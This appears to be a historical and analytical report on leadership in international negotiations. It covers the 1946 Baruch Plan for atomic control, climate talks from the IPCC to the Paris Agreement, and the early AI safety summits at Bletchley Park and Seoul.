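In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy. The committee passed the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, taught the others about atomic energy and led the drafting. After seven weeks of nearly full-time work they delivered what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, 1946).

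The consultants thought that the obvious treaty, a ban on atomic bombs checked only by inspection, would fail because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. If governments could legally run such plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with the output. The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the UN should own all uranium and thorium and run every mine, refinery and plant that could contribute to a weapon. An inspector who found anyone else running one would then know at once that something was wrong.

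States could still have power stations and research reactors, using fuel from the Authority that had been "denatured" by adding another isotope to make it useless as an explosive. The consultants admitted that a determined government might be able to reverse this. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about AI, reports that other scientists soon criticised the idea and that it never worked as hoped. The line between safe and dangerous activities, on which the scheme depended, was therefore less clear than it looked.

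The Authority would also spread its plants among countries. If the regime broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have a large head start. Baruch later estimated that a government could make a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. So the scheme would have given other countries some warning but could not have ruled out a bomb.

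Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces a passage in which the consultants acknowledged that their plan would end the American monopoly sooner. They argued that the monopoly would end anyway. They did not say when the United States should stop making bombs, or whether it should destroy its existing ones or hand them to the UN.

### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a wealthy financier, to represent the United States on the Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report and obtained the power to revise it. He presented his version in a speech on 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority but let private companies do more of the mining and refining under its licence.

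Baruch's most conspicuous addition was punishment. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the earlier report had relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences ranging from possessing a bomb to obstructing the Authority's staff. Because the UN Charter allowed any of the five permanent members to veto its own punishment, he also proposed that the veto should not protect violators.

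Acheson and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, both thought the veto clause was pointless. Wallace argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the other members would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules. The clause therefore gained the United States very little. It mattered more to the Soviet government, because the United States and its friends had a majority in the UN and the veto was the Soviets' main protection against them.

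Baruch also wanted the Authority to begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after the whole system was working. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

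| | Acheson–Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Soviet proposal, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | Authority owns and runs them, including all mines | Authority owns or manages them; more mining left to companies | States keep them but promise not to make bombs |
| Punishment | No automatic penalties | Swift and certain, with no veto | Under each state's own laws; veto stays |
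| Early steps | Authority set up; states share information in stages | Survey of uranium and thorium | Ban on making and using bombs |
| American bombs | Given up at the end, with no date | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented his government's draft treaty five days after Baruch's speech. He later told the Security Council (UN Security Council, *Hundred and sixth meeting*, 1947) that the American plan was one-sided because it would preserve one country's monopoly while the others spent years negotiating controls. He argued that governments had already agreed to ban poison gas, so they could ban atomic bombs immediately and work out inspection afterwards. A Dutch delegate had answered this point in July 1946 by observing that countries had broken earlier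 bans on weapons.

Gromyko's original draft left punishment to national courts. By the end of July he was telling delegates that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, though he still thought the Americans exaggerated the value of inspection (Papers Past, *Atomic Energy Control*).

The Soviet position changed further in the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 12 October, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

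In December the General Assembly unanimously called for treaties that would both ban atomic weapons and set up inspection. The resolution did not settle which should come first, and each side then cited it to support the sequence it preferred. Baruch had already begun pressing for a vote on his principles. The Commission adopted them on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

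The Soviet Union and the majority still disagreed about both the order of steps and the veto over punishments. In *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, a report for the New York Herald Tribune, Kihss (1946) called the veto the only major difference left. Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could take their daily decisions by majority, but in the same meeting he asked for an immediate ban on atomic weapons, which the majority wanted only as part of a complete system of control. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant that the ten votes had little effect.

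### Power that bought little

The United States fit hegemonic stability theory's description of a dominant power as well as any country ever has, but it could not use its monopoly on the atomic bomb to influence Stalin. Byrnes had already found in 1945 that the bomb did not help him in talks with Soviet diplomats. Some generals and writers wanted to threaten war, but the public was tired of fighting, the army was shrinking, and the Soviet Union would probably have responded to any attack by invading western Europe. The arsenal was also tiny. A military staff plan in January 1946 assumed that the air force would need 196 bombs, including reserves, but the country had only about seven at the end of the year.

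In the ozone talks, American negotiators could threaten South Korea with lost exports if it stayed outside the treaty. The Soviet Union, by contrast, would lose nothing it already had by staying outside Baruch's Authority. It would forgo help with peaceful atomic energy and a distant promise of American disarmament. Its own bomb programme, which Stalin had made urgent in August 1945, would continue.

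American officials also felt little need to offer more. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually told them that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away. In 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing this openly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. If Truman had known how soon the American monopoly would end, trading it away would have seemed a smaller loss.

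### Scientists who designed the plan but lost control of it

Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants exercised intellectual leadership within the American government. Their report gave officials a plan for an institution that looked workable, and Baruch based most of the Authority in his plan on it. Truman had already committed himself to seeking international control in November 1945, so the consultants did not persuade the government to pursue it. Groups of atomic scientists had helped build public support for international control.

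The scientists then quickly lost influence. Truman had come to dislike Oppenheimer, whom he called a "cry-baby scientist", and the scientists had no response prepared when he appointed Baruch. Many of them were also busy with the domestic fight over whether civilians or the military should run atomic energy. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 had made the scientists' openness look dangerous.

Experts had even less influence in Moscow. In the ozone talks, European and American modellers could run the same scenarios and compare answers. Soviet and American physicists could not share their most important results, and Stalin took the decisions himself. Skobel'tsyn's letter is the best sign that an expert moved the Soviet position, because the position changed soon afterwards. But Molotov also told Stalin that the Americans were scoring points over the missing controls, and this explains the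 change at least as well.

### No broker both sides would accept

Baruch could not be a broker, because he spoke for one side and had staked his reputation on the veto clause. Kihss describes a few people who tried to find a compromise. General Andrew McNaughton of Canada had worked hard for harmony, and several delegations looked for wording that would remove the veto without naming it. On the last day the Dutch delegate suggested voting on the veto clauses separately, then dropped the idea. Oscar Lange of Poland proposed that the chairman forward written reservations with the commission's report.

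None of the possible mediators was well placed. Canada had signed the November 1945 declaration with the United States and Britain, the Netherlands voted with the Americans, and Poland was within the Soviet sphere. No neutral country such as Sweden or Switzerland had a seat. UN staff would have faced suspicion too, since Skobel'tsyn expected any international authority to be American in practice. The Mexican physicist Manuel Sandoval Vallarta chaired the final meeting only because it was his country's turn.

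A trusted broker might have settled the dispute over the veto. Baruch had told the American public so often that his position on the veto was essential that he could hardly abandon it himself, and Young thought an outsider could release negotiators from this kind of commitment. The order of steps was harder to settle. In December 1945, State Department officials had tried to make it more flexible with a plan that let one stage begin before the previous one was complete. Byrnes took the plan to Moscow, but Truman was angry that key passages on stages were missing, and Byrnes had to put them back. This inventive option therefore met opposition in Washington before the Commission had begun its work.

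### Whether there was a deal to find

The main alternative to any explanation based on leadership is that the contract zone was empty, meaning that no agreement would have been acceptable to both sides. Under the sequence the Americans proposed, the United States could stop after the survey, keeping its bombs and knowing where the Soviet mines were. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would destroy its bombs first, and the Soviet Union could then refuse inspection and build its own. Exchanging a few bombs at a time for limited access would have spread the risk, but it would also have revealed how few bombs the United States had.

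Inspection raised a similar problem. To reassure Washington, inspectors would have needed enough access to learn the location of Soviet plants, which American bombers could then attack. If they had seen less, Washington would still have feared a secret programme. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any level of access would have satisfied both governments.

The available evidence of the two governments' private views points the same way. Baruch and his team preferred no agreement to further concessions, and Truman had lost interest by mid-1946. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The cables show that Stalin approved better arguments and some compromise wording, but the Wilson Center cautions that this does not mean he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet evidence is thinner than the American, and hindsight may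 have influenced Gromyko's memory. Even so, it is hard to name terms that both leaders would have signed in 1946, and a better negotiator than Baruch would probably have failed too, though with less acrimony.

The Commission was gone by 1952, but in 1957 governments agreed on something smaller, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about superintelligent AI, suggests that partial, targeted controls may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Comparing the agency with Baruch's plan is not quite fair to Baruch, because by 1957 both superpowers had large arsenals and the agency did not ask either to give them up.

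### Zaidi and Dafoe on new technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They think better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, which needed very different circumstances to succeed, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides. They are more struck that a frightening technology and a sense of crisis turned a proposal that would normally have seemed naive into official American policy within a year of Hiroshima.

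Much of Zaidi and Dafoe's advice therefore concerns building support at home. Supporters of control had different motives, and hard-headed ones like Baruch were valuable for their influence but left as soon as the talks stalled. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend a "political entrepreneur" to hold such a coalition together. Byrnes had neglected domestic support in 1945, when he left powerful senators out of his plans and they undermined him. Zaidi and Dafoe also advise technical experts to learn politics and find allies, and warn that secrecy lets a few officials win arguments they should lose, as Groves did. Holding a coalition together is a more modest role than brokering a treaty, but it fits the evidence better, since the American coalition could have lasted longer without making Stalin more willing to sign.

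Zaidi and Dafoe list many ways AI differs from atomic energy, most of which make control harder. Private companies develop AI, whereas governments owned the early nuclear industry. AI is already in use across the economy, so restricting it would cost more, and it has no obvious equivalent of uranium to secure. Nuclear tests and missiles are also easier to detect from outside a country than AI development. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe saw no similar point at which more capable AI stops being an advantage. Delegates in 1946 also knew what had happened to Hiroshima, but people may have to regulate AI before it has done any comparable harm.

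Some differences between 1946 and today favour agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers know more about one another than Truman and Stalin did, and that their interests are less incompatible. They wrote this in 2021, however, and the US–China talks on AI are a better guide to whether it still holds. They also warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. They therefore put more weight on how officials formed their beliefs and reacted to events than on the talks' failure.

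## Climate negotiations from 1988 to Paris: ideas first, power later

Climate scientists kept their influence longer than the scientists who designed the American plan for atomic energy in 1946, who lost control of it within months. They began pressing for action in the 1980s, before most governments had a climate policy, and governments adopted a treaty in 1992. But governments didn't agree on what every country should do about its emissions until 2015, and the central terms of that agreement came from an American proposal.

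### How scientists put climate on the agenda

Physicists had known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and measurements from the late 1950s on showed that its concentration was rising. The first World Climate Conference, in 1979, led to a series of workshops at Villach, Austria, though it did not ask governments to do anything. In 1985 scientists at Villach concluded that the first half of the twenty-first century would bring a larger rise in average temperature than any in human history. Warrilow (2017) calls this meeting the first truly international scientific assessment of climate change. The participants attended as individuals, so no government had to approve what they wrote.

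After the Vienna Convention on ozone, Mostafa Tolba wanted a climate treaty too. In July 1986 UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and an international council of scientific bodies set up an advisory group of six experts. They included Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who had taken part in almost every international climate assessment since 1970. According to *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997), Bolin later recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle".

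Another member found foundation money for two workshops in 1987, where participants proposed that governments keep warming below 0.1°C per decade. In June 1988 a conference in Toronto called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from 1988 levels by 2005. A small group of energy experts had worked out that figure. Agrawala objected that deciding how much warming is tolerable is a value judgement, which scientists are not qualified to make for everyone else.

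Tolba had also written to George Shultz, the American secretary of state, urging him to act. American agencies disagreed about climate even more than about ozone. In 1983 the National Research Council had advised waiting for better evidence, while the EPA had warned of possible catastrophe. The agencies could not settle on a policy, but they agreed to ask for an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. The United States took this idea to the WMO in May 1987. The WMO and UNEP founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) the following year, with Bolin as its chairman.

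Some of the IPCC's founders wanted to restrain scientists as well as listen to them. In a review of research on climate governance, Allan (2014) writes that the panel was meant to "reassert governmental control" over the scientific process. Allan also gives several reasons why climate reached the agenda: Bolin and a small group of like-minded scientists publicised the findings, the ozone hole had made people worry about the atmosphere, and a heat wave struck North America in the summer of 1988.

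The heat wave cannot explain the American request for a panel, which came a year earlier. In *Early international assessments of climate change* (2010), Bolin also wrote that the issue reached the UN General Assembly in 1987, and he credited the scientific assessments. He was not a neutral witness, but the dates support his account. The hot summer probably contributed more to the public attention that followed.

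### Line-by-line approval and the 1992 convention

The IPCC reviews published studies rather than doing its own research. Its authors work in three groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of warming and the possible responses. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then meet with the leading authors to approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. A single delegation can hold up a sentence, but the authors can refuse any wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which governments accept without line-by-line approval.

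*Origin and design*, a chapter on the panel's history, points out that this arrangement gave policymakers a direct way to influence the panel's work. Governments with large oil industries have used it to soften conclusions. But a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it when treaty talks begin. The process tends to produce cautious statements that are hard to attack, and these are more useful to a negotiator than bold statements from six experts whom nobody appointed to speak for governments.

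The panel's first report came out in 1990, and in December the General Assembly opened negotiations on a convention. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired them, credited the IPCC with making the treaty possible by educating government officials. This is about as strong as evidence for intellectual leadership gets, because the report has a date, governments responded to it within months, and Ripert said it had mattered.

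The terms of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in May 1992, owed more to power. Its objective is to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but the negotiators did not define "dangerous". European governments wanted binding limits. The United States, then the largest emitter, refused, and developed countries agreed only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. *Leadership and climate talks* reports that small "green" states joined the scientists late in the agenda-setting stage, as opponents of strong action were also organising.

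### Why shared science did not produce agreed limits

In the ozone talks, a common unit of damage helped negotiators reach a deal. Climate negotiators had one too, since the IPCC's first report compared greenhouse gases by their "global warming potential", the warming from a kilogram of each gas relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. This let them add up a country's emissions of different gases, but they could not agree on what share of the global total each country was entitled to.

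In 2015, China produced about 29% of the world's emissions and the United States 14%, so by that measure China should have done more. But China had over four times as many people, and the average American was responsible for roughly twice as much as the average Chinese. The United States had also emitted more than any other country since industrialisation began. Scientists can calculate these figures, but choosing among them is a question of fairness. Roberts (2011), in *Multipolarity and the new world disorder*, argued that the negotiations came down to different ideas of justice in rich and poor countries.

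The 1992 convention dealt with this by declaring that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities" and listing the developed countries in annexes. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 sharpened the division by setting binding limits only for developed countries, which would cut their combined emissions by about 5% from 1990 levels.

The American Senate had already rejected that division. In July 1997, five months before Kyoto, it voted unanimously against any treaty that would limit American emissions without also committing developing countries to limits in the same period, or that would seriously harm the economy. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol anyway but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. China's emissions, which the protocol did not limit, grew quickly and overtook America's in about 2007.

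The cost of cutting emissions made all of this harder. Unlike CFCs, fossil fuels were used in nearly every business and household, and in the United States their producers had strong allies in the White House when the talks began. No government could credibly threaten to stop importing everything made with coal, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol could with refrigerators containing CFCs. Better evidence made governments more worried about warming, but each could still reasonably hope that others would pay to prevent it.

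### Copenhagen, 2009

Governments had set a deadline of December 2009 to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first set of limits. The European Union wanted a new treaty with binding limits and a timetable. It had promised to cut its own emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, and offered 30% if other rich countries made comparable efforts. Barack Obama's administration wanted non-binding pledges from all the major emitters, including China and India. Those two countries opposed any binding limit on themselves.

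Denmark chaired the conference badly. Connie Hedegaard, the minister who had prepared it, had disagreed about strategy with Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen's office. On the second day a newspaper published a draft that the Danes had shown to only a few governments. Many developing countries thought it favoured the rich, and they stopped trusting the chair. Rasmussen replaced Hedegaard as president of the conference for the final days, when more than a hundred leaders were arriving and the official text was still full of bracketed wording that had not been agreed.

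On the last day of the Copenhagen conference, Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord, in a closed meeting without the EU. Robyn Eckersley's *Rethinking leadership* reports that many delegations regarded it as a self-interested deal among large emitters. When Rasmussen presented it to the full conference that night, several countries objected to how it had been negotiated, and the conference "took note" of it without adopting it. The EU had long been seen as a climate leader, but *The European Union at the Copenhagen Climate Negotiations* (Groen and Niemann, 2012) describes its effectiveness there as contested.

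Even an excellent chair at Copenhagen could not have obtained the treaty the EU wanted, because the United States, China and India would have refused it. The chair's conduct mattered more to whether other countries would accept the deal the large emitters did want. A year later in Cancún, Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, ran much more open consultations, and the parties formally adopted most of the Copenhagen Accord, with only Bolivia objecting. Some governments had also had another year to get used to the idea, but the contrast is still some of the better evidence that a presidency can make a difference.

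### From negotiated limits to national pledges

In 2011 the parties decided to negotiate a new agreement by 2015 that would apply to all of them. American officials proposed its basic design in two papers in 2013. In March they suggested that countries define their own contributions, arguing that governments are more likely to join an agreement if they have chosen what to do under it. In October they added that these contributions should be kept outside the treaty text, which implied that they would not be binding.

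The EU wanted countries to propose commitments, let others review them for fairness and scientific adequacy, and then make them legally binding in the treaty. African countries and small islands also wanted commitments reviewed in advance. China, India and other members of the Like-Minded Developing Countries bloc opposed such a review most strongly. In Warsaw that November, the parties adopted the American formula and invited every country to prepare an "intended nationally determined contribution".

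| | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Paris Agreement, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who limits emissions | Developed countries | All major emitters | All parties |
| Who chooses a country's target | Negotiators | Its own government | Its own government |
| Binding duty | Meet the target | None | Submit a pledge, report on progress and make a new pledge every five years |
| Temperature goal | None | Below 2°C | Well below 2°C, with efforts toward 1.5°C |

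This change enlarged the contract zone. Under negotiated limits, other countries might impose a burdensome target on a government, so a government that expected one had reason to stay out. A government that writes its own pledge can hardly be worse off for joining, but it may promise only what it would have done anyway.

China and the United States still disagreed about whether rich and poor countries should have different obligations. On 11 November 2014, Obama and Xi Jinping announced their pledges together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions by 26–28% from 2005 levels by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The joint announcement was an American idea, and officials had spent more than a year preparing it.

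Obama and Xi accepted different kinds of target for their two countries, showing how the old principle could survive without the old list. They referred to common but differentiated responsibilities "in light of different national circumstances". The same phrase appeared in the decision that the parties adopted in Lima a month later and in two articles of the Paris Agreement, which makes the announcement's effect unusually easy to trace. The announcement also put pressure on India, which could no longer count on China to hold out beside it. But the parties had accepted national pledges a year earlier, so the announcement cannot be the source of the agreement's basic design.

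### Paris, 2015

France's foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, presided over the Paris conference. His team had consulted governments throughout the year and promised them there would be no secret text. About 150 leaders spoke on the first day and then left the work to their negotiators, whereas in Copenhagen leaders had arrived at the end and tried to draft an agreement themselves. Fabius gave new drafts to all the delegations together and asked ministers from rich and poor countries to lead consultations on the hardest issues.

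In the last hours of the Paris talks, American lawyers noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" adopt emission targets for their whole economies, where they had expected "should". "Shall" would have created a legal obligation, and the administration would probably have needed the Senate's consent. The secretariat read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and Fabius brought down his gavel before anyone objected. He could do this because delegates trusted him as chair, and the Danish chairs could hardly have done the same in 2009.

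In *Leaders, Pioneers and Followers in Environmental Governance*, Liefferink, Andersen and colleagues use the two presidencies to show how much entrepreneurial leadership matters, calling Denmark's relatively ineffective and France's highly effective. The comparison somewhat overstates France's effectiveness. By early 2015 negotiators could already see roughly what the agreement would look like, and some 185 countries submitted pledges before or during the conference, so Fabius did not have to work out the basic terms of a deal, as Denmark did.

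Smaller countries also shaped the agreement. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, started what became the High Ambition Coalition and led it with the EU. The coalition brought together the EU's 28 members and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific states. Its best-known demand was a goal of 1.5°C, which had not originally come from the United States, China or the EU. The United States joined the coalition a week into the talks, and countries agreed to pursue efforts toward the goal. De Brum represented a country of about 50,000 people and had little to offer or threaten with, so this is a clear case of brokerage, although the islands' plight gave him a moral authority that most brokers lack.

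*Climate change from Copenhagen to Paris* (Parker and Karlsson, 2017) credits the EU's part in the coalition with helping to secure reviews every five years, although some countries wanted them every ten years. It also notes that the pledges made before Paris would have led to at least 2.7°C of warming even if every country had carried them out in full.

Obama could join the agreement without the Senate, as he had joined the mercury convention, because the parts that bound the United States added little to existing law. The agreement entered into force in November 2016, after at least 55 countries with 55% of the world's emissions had joined. But a later president could also leave without the Senate. Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, Joe Biden brought it back in 2021, and Trump took it out again in his second term.

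### Whether great powers that cooperate are leading

China and the United States together produced over 40% of the world's emissions, so no climate agreement could work well without them. Liefferink and his co-authors treat a country's share of the problem as a source of structural power, since a large polluter can offer to stop polluting. Eckersley asked whether a country is a leader simply because it is powerful, pollutes heavily and agrees to cooperate.

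Scholars had disagreed about whether a leader must look beyond its own interests. In 1994 Arild Underdal defined leadership as an unequal relationship in which one actor guides others toward a certain goal over a period of time. That goal could be anything, including the leader's own profit. A year later Raino Malnes argued that a leader must also consider the interests of a wider group. Eckersley sided with Malnes, arguing that if leadership includes using threats and payments to pursue one's own goals, the word adds nothing to "domination" or "successful bargaining".

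She proposed three tests of leadership. A leader must influence the result more than others do, show commitment to a purpose the group shares, and win followers' consent without coercing them. That consent can be grudging. In UN talks, she accepted a lack of objections at the final session as evidence of consent, provided there had been no coercion, bribery or irregular procedure.

By these tests the United States led from 2013 to 2015. The rules on national pledges closely followed its 2013 papers, and it sought terms that every group could accept and gave ground on the temperature goal. Eckersley called this leadership "transactional", meaning American diplomats assembled a package without changing what the other parties wanted. She described China as mainly a "defensive co-operator". China supported the talks but concentrated on protecting its own freedom of action and that of its bloc,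 and it returned to the bloc's hard line at Lima within weeks of the Beijing announcement. In the last days in Paris, however, Chinese negotiators helped the Americans and the French broker compromises.

China arguably did more at home than the United States. It greatly expanded renewable energy and closed many of its dirtiest coal plants. One group of analysts considered its pledge a fair share for a developing country and the American pledge well below a fair share. Eckersley explained that Obama's officials wanted to lead the negotiations and their Chinese counterparts did not. Chinese delegates also had less freedom to depart from their instructions, which made it hard for them to improvise a compromise.

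Eckersley's distinction is helpful for China, whose importance to the agreement is easy to mistake for leadership. It works less well for the United States. American officials needed an agreement that would not need Senate approval, and the one they proposed happened to suit China and India. It is hard to tell from the outside how far the Americans were serving a common purpose and how far they had found partners with similar interests. The consent test is also rather easy to pass. Eckersley acknowledged that vulnerable countries often accept weak rules because having no rules would be worse. Consent given for that reason is not very free.

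Eckersley's definition would also exclude the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, at least where they forced a country to join. Young's broader definition is more useful for explaining why governments reach agreements, because threats change what they accept, while Eckersley's is more useful for assessing whether they will consider the result legitimate.

### Whom the participants saw as leaders

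Parker, Karlsson, Mattias Hjerpe and their colleagues surveyed participants at eight annual UN climate summits from 2008 to 2015, collecting 3,661 questionnaires. About 42% of the respondents were negotiators or other government representatives, and the rest were mostly researchers and members of non-governmental organisations. The team asked which countries, groups or organisations had "a leading role in climate negotiations", and respondents could name as many as they liked, or none.

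| Share of respondents naming each as a leader | 2008 (Poznań) | 2009 (Copenhagen) | 2012 (Doha) | 2015 (Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 62% | 46% | 51% | 41% |
| United States | 27% | 53% | 39% | 59% |
| China | 47% | 48% | 48% | 54% |

None of these three was consistently above 50%, but no other country or group came close to them. The Group of 77 usually got between 20% and 30%. Parker and Karlsson described the result as a "fragmented leadership landscape". The same team's earlier analysis of the first survey, *Fragmented climate change leadership* (2012), argues that the outcome in Copenhagen makes more sense if one studies the demand for leaders as well as the supply.

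Opinions also differed by region. In Paris, 81% of North American respondents named the United States, but only 35% of Africans did. Just 17% of Africans named the EU, although many African governments were its allies in the High Ambition Coalition. Some respondents may have answered before the coalition became public in the second week. Only 48% of government delegates named the United States, compared with 67% of everyone else.

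The share of respondents who saw the United States as a leader changed much faster than American power did, so respondents were not simply naming the strongest countries. Among government delegates, the share rose from 19% in 2008, the last year of the Bush administration, to 47% a year later. It fell after Congress failed to pass a climate law, and recovered when Obama began using regulations instead. But the answers could also reflect prominence. More than half of the respondents named the United States in Copenhagen, at a summit most of the world considered a failure, so recognition is a poor guide to whether a leader has helped others to agree.

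*Climate change leaders and followers* (Parker, Karlsson and Hjerpe, 2015) examined what made a leader acceptable, using the surveys from 2008 to 2011. According to Eckersley's account of the results, respondents cared most that a leader seem devoted to the common good. Of the four kinds of leadership, they ranked structural leadership last. The survey described it as the ability to provide resources and inducements.

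People may not know, or may not want to admit, why they follow someone. The respondents who ranked resources last also kept naming the world's largest economies. A plausible reading is that size gets a country considered, and its conduct then determines whether others see it as a leader or only as an obstacle.

Outside the climate talks, size seems to matter less. In *Role Perceptions in Global Environmental Negotiations*, Ohler and Delreux surveyed 659 delegates who took part in talks on biodiversity, chemicals and general environmental policy in 2018 and 2019. They asked separately about each country's ambition, activity and influence, because a country can be ambitious and active without being influential. Delegates most often rated the EU, Norway and the African Group high on all three. Many respondents rated a country high on everything or low on everything, which suggests that some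 were reporting a general impression. Only 21% of invited delegates replied, and the surveys on biodiversity and chemicals did not ask about the United States, which is not a party to those treaties.

### What leadership by example adds

Later authors mostly kept Young's three kinds of leadership under other names, calling intellectual leadership "ideational" or "cognitive" and entrepreneurial leadership "instrumental". The main addition is leadership by example, which they call "directional", "unilateral" or "exemplary". A country that leads this way acts at home, where the other parties can observe it, whereas Young's three kinds all work on those parties directly.

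*Leadership and International Climate Cooperation*, a survey of economics research, describes three ways in which one country's action might influence others. Other countries may do their part out of fairness because the leader has done so. They may take the leader's action as a sign that the problem is serious or that the policy is worthwhile. Or the leader may make it cheaper and less risky to follow. Germany, for example, guaranteed high prices for solar power in the 2000s, which helped build an industry that later sold much cheaper panels worldwide.

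One country's example can also lead others to do less. If one country burns less oil, the price falls and others may burn more. They may also leave the work to the country that has already started. Whether other countries follow therefore depends on the situation as much as on the leader's sincerity.

In 2017 Duncan Liefferink and Rüdiger Wurzel classified countries by how ambitious they are at home and how hard they try to influence others. A "pioneer" adopts strict policies for its own reasons, without seeking followers, while a "pusher" adopts them and urges others to follow. A "symbolic leader" urges others on without doing much itself, and a "laggard" does neither. Some pushers act regardless of what other countries do, but some make their ambition conditional, as the EU did in Copenhagen when it offered to cut emissions by 30% if other countries made comparable efforts.

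These categories describe what countries intend and do at home, not what they achieve in negotiations. The EU counted as a pusher in Copenhagen, but it attracted few followers and was absent when the large emitters settled the Accord. Eckersley doubts that setting an example alone is often enough in a difficult negotiation. It may work mainly by making other kinds of leadership credible. American delegates could ask more of China after Obama had begun to regulate power stations, even though Congress would not support him.

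Leadership by example matters more once an agreement consists of pledges. Kyoto required each developed country to meet its limit whatever its neighbours did, whereas the Paris Agreement lets each government decide every five years how much to promise. A government's main reasons to promise more are domestic politics, falling costs and the behaviour of other countries. Eckersley concluded that the Paris Agreement now most needs countries that act first at home in the hope that others will follow.

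## AI summits and the UN dialogue: governments and officials as brokers

The Paris Agreement requires each government to set an emission target of its own choosing. Governments that meet to discuss AI have asked less of each other. Between November 2023 and February 2026 they held four summits, in Britain, South Korea, France and India, and took on no binding obligations at any of them. In July 2026 they met in Geneva for a UN Global Dialogue, whose organisers had no mandate to negotiate an agreement.

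The organiser of such a meeting chooses the subject, invites governments and persuades them to come. A broker also has to get them to accept the same terms, as Tommy Koh did with the charges for seabed mining. A government can attend a meeting, and even sign the closing statement, without changing its position on anything.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced that the UK would host the first global summit on AI safety. His officials had about five months to prepare. They limited the agenda to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and published a paper on its risks before the delegates arrived. They also invited China, over the objections of several members of Sunak's party.

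The summit opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that they should study the danger together, and they backed an international scientific report on it. The UK government's statement as chair listed subjects on which countries might cooperate, such as evaluating models and developing standards, but it did not list any duties.

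Britain deliberately invited China, and both leading AI powers signed. It is harder to show that either changed its position. President Biden had already obtained voluntary safety promises from American companies in July, and he signed a long executive order on AI two days before the summit. On the second day Sunak announced a more specific plan, which did not include China, for governments to test new models before release. Britain had persuaded governments to describe a problem in the same words, which is useful while an agenda is forming, but nobody had yet proposed terms that a broker could reconcile.

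South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in May 2024. Their main achievement was a set of promises from 16 AI companies, including Zhipu, from China. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit in Paris. In it, the company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below that level, and commit not to develop or release a model if it could not. Csernatoni (2024) points out in *The AI Governance Arms Race* that these Frontier AI Safety Commitments were voluntary, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

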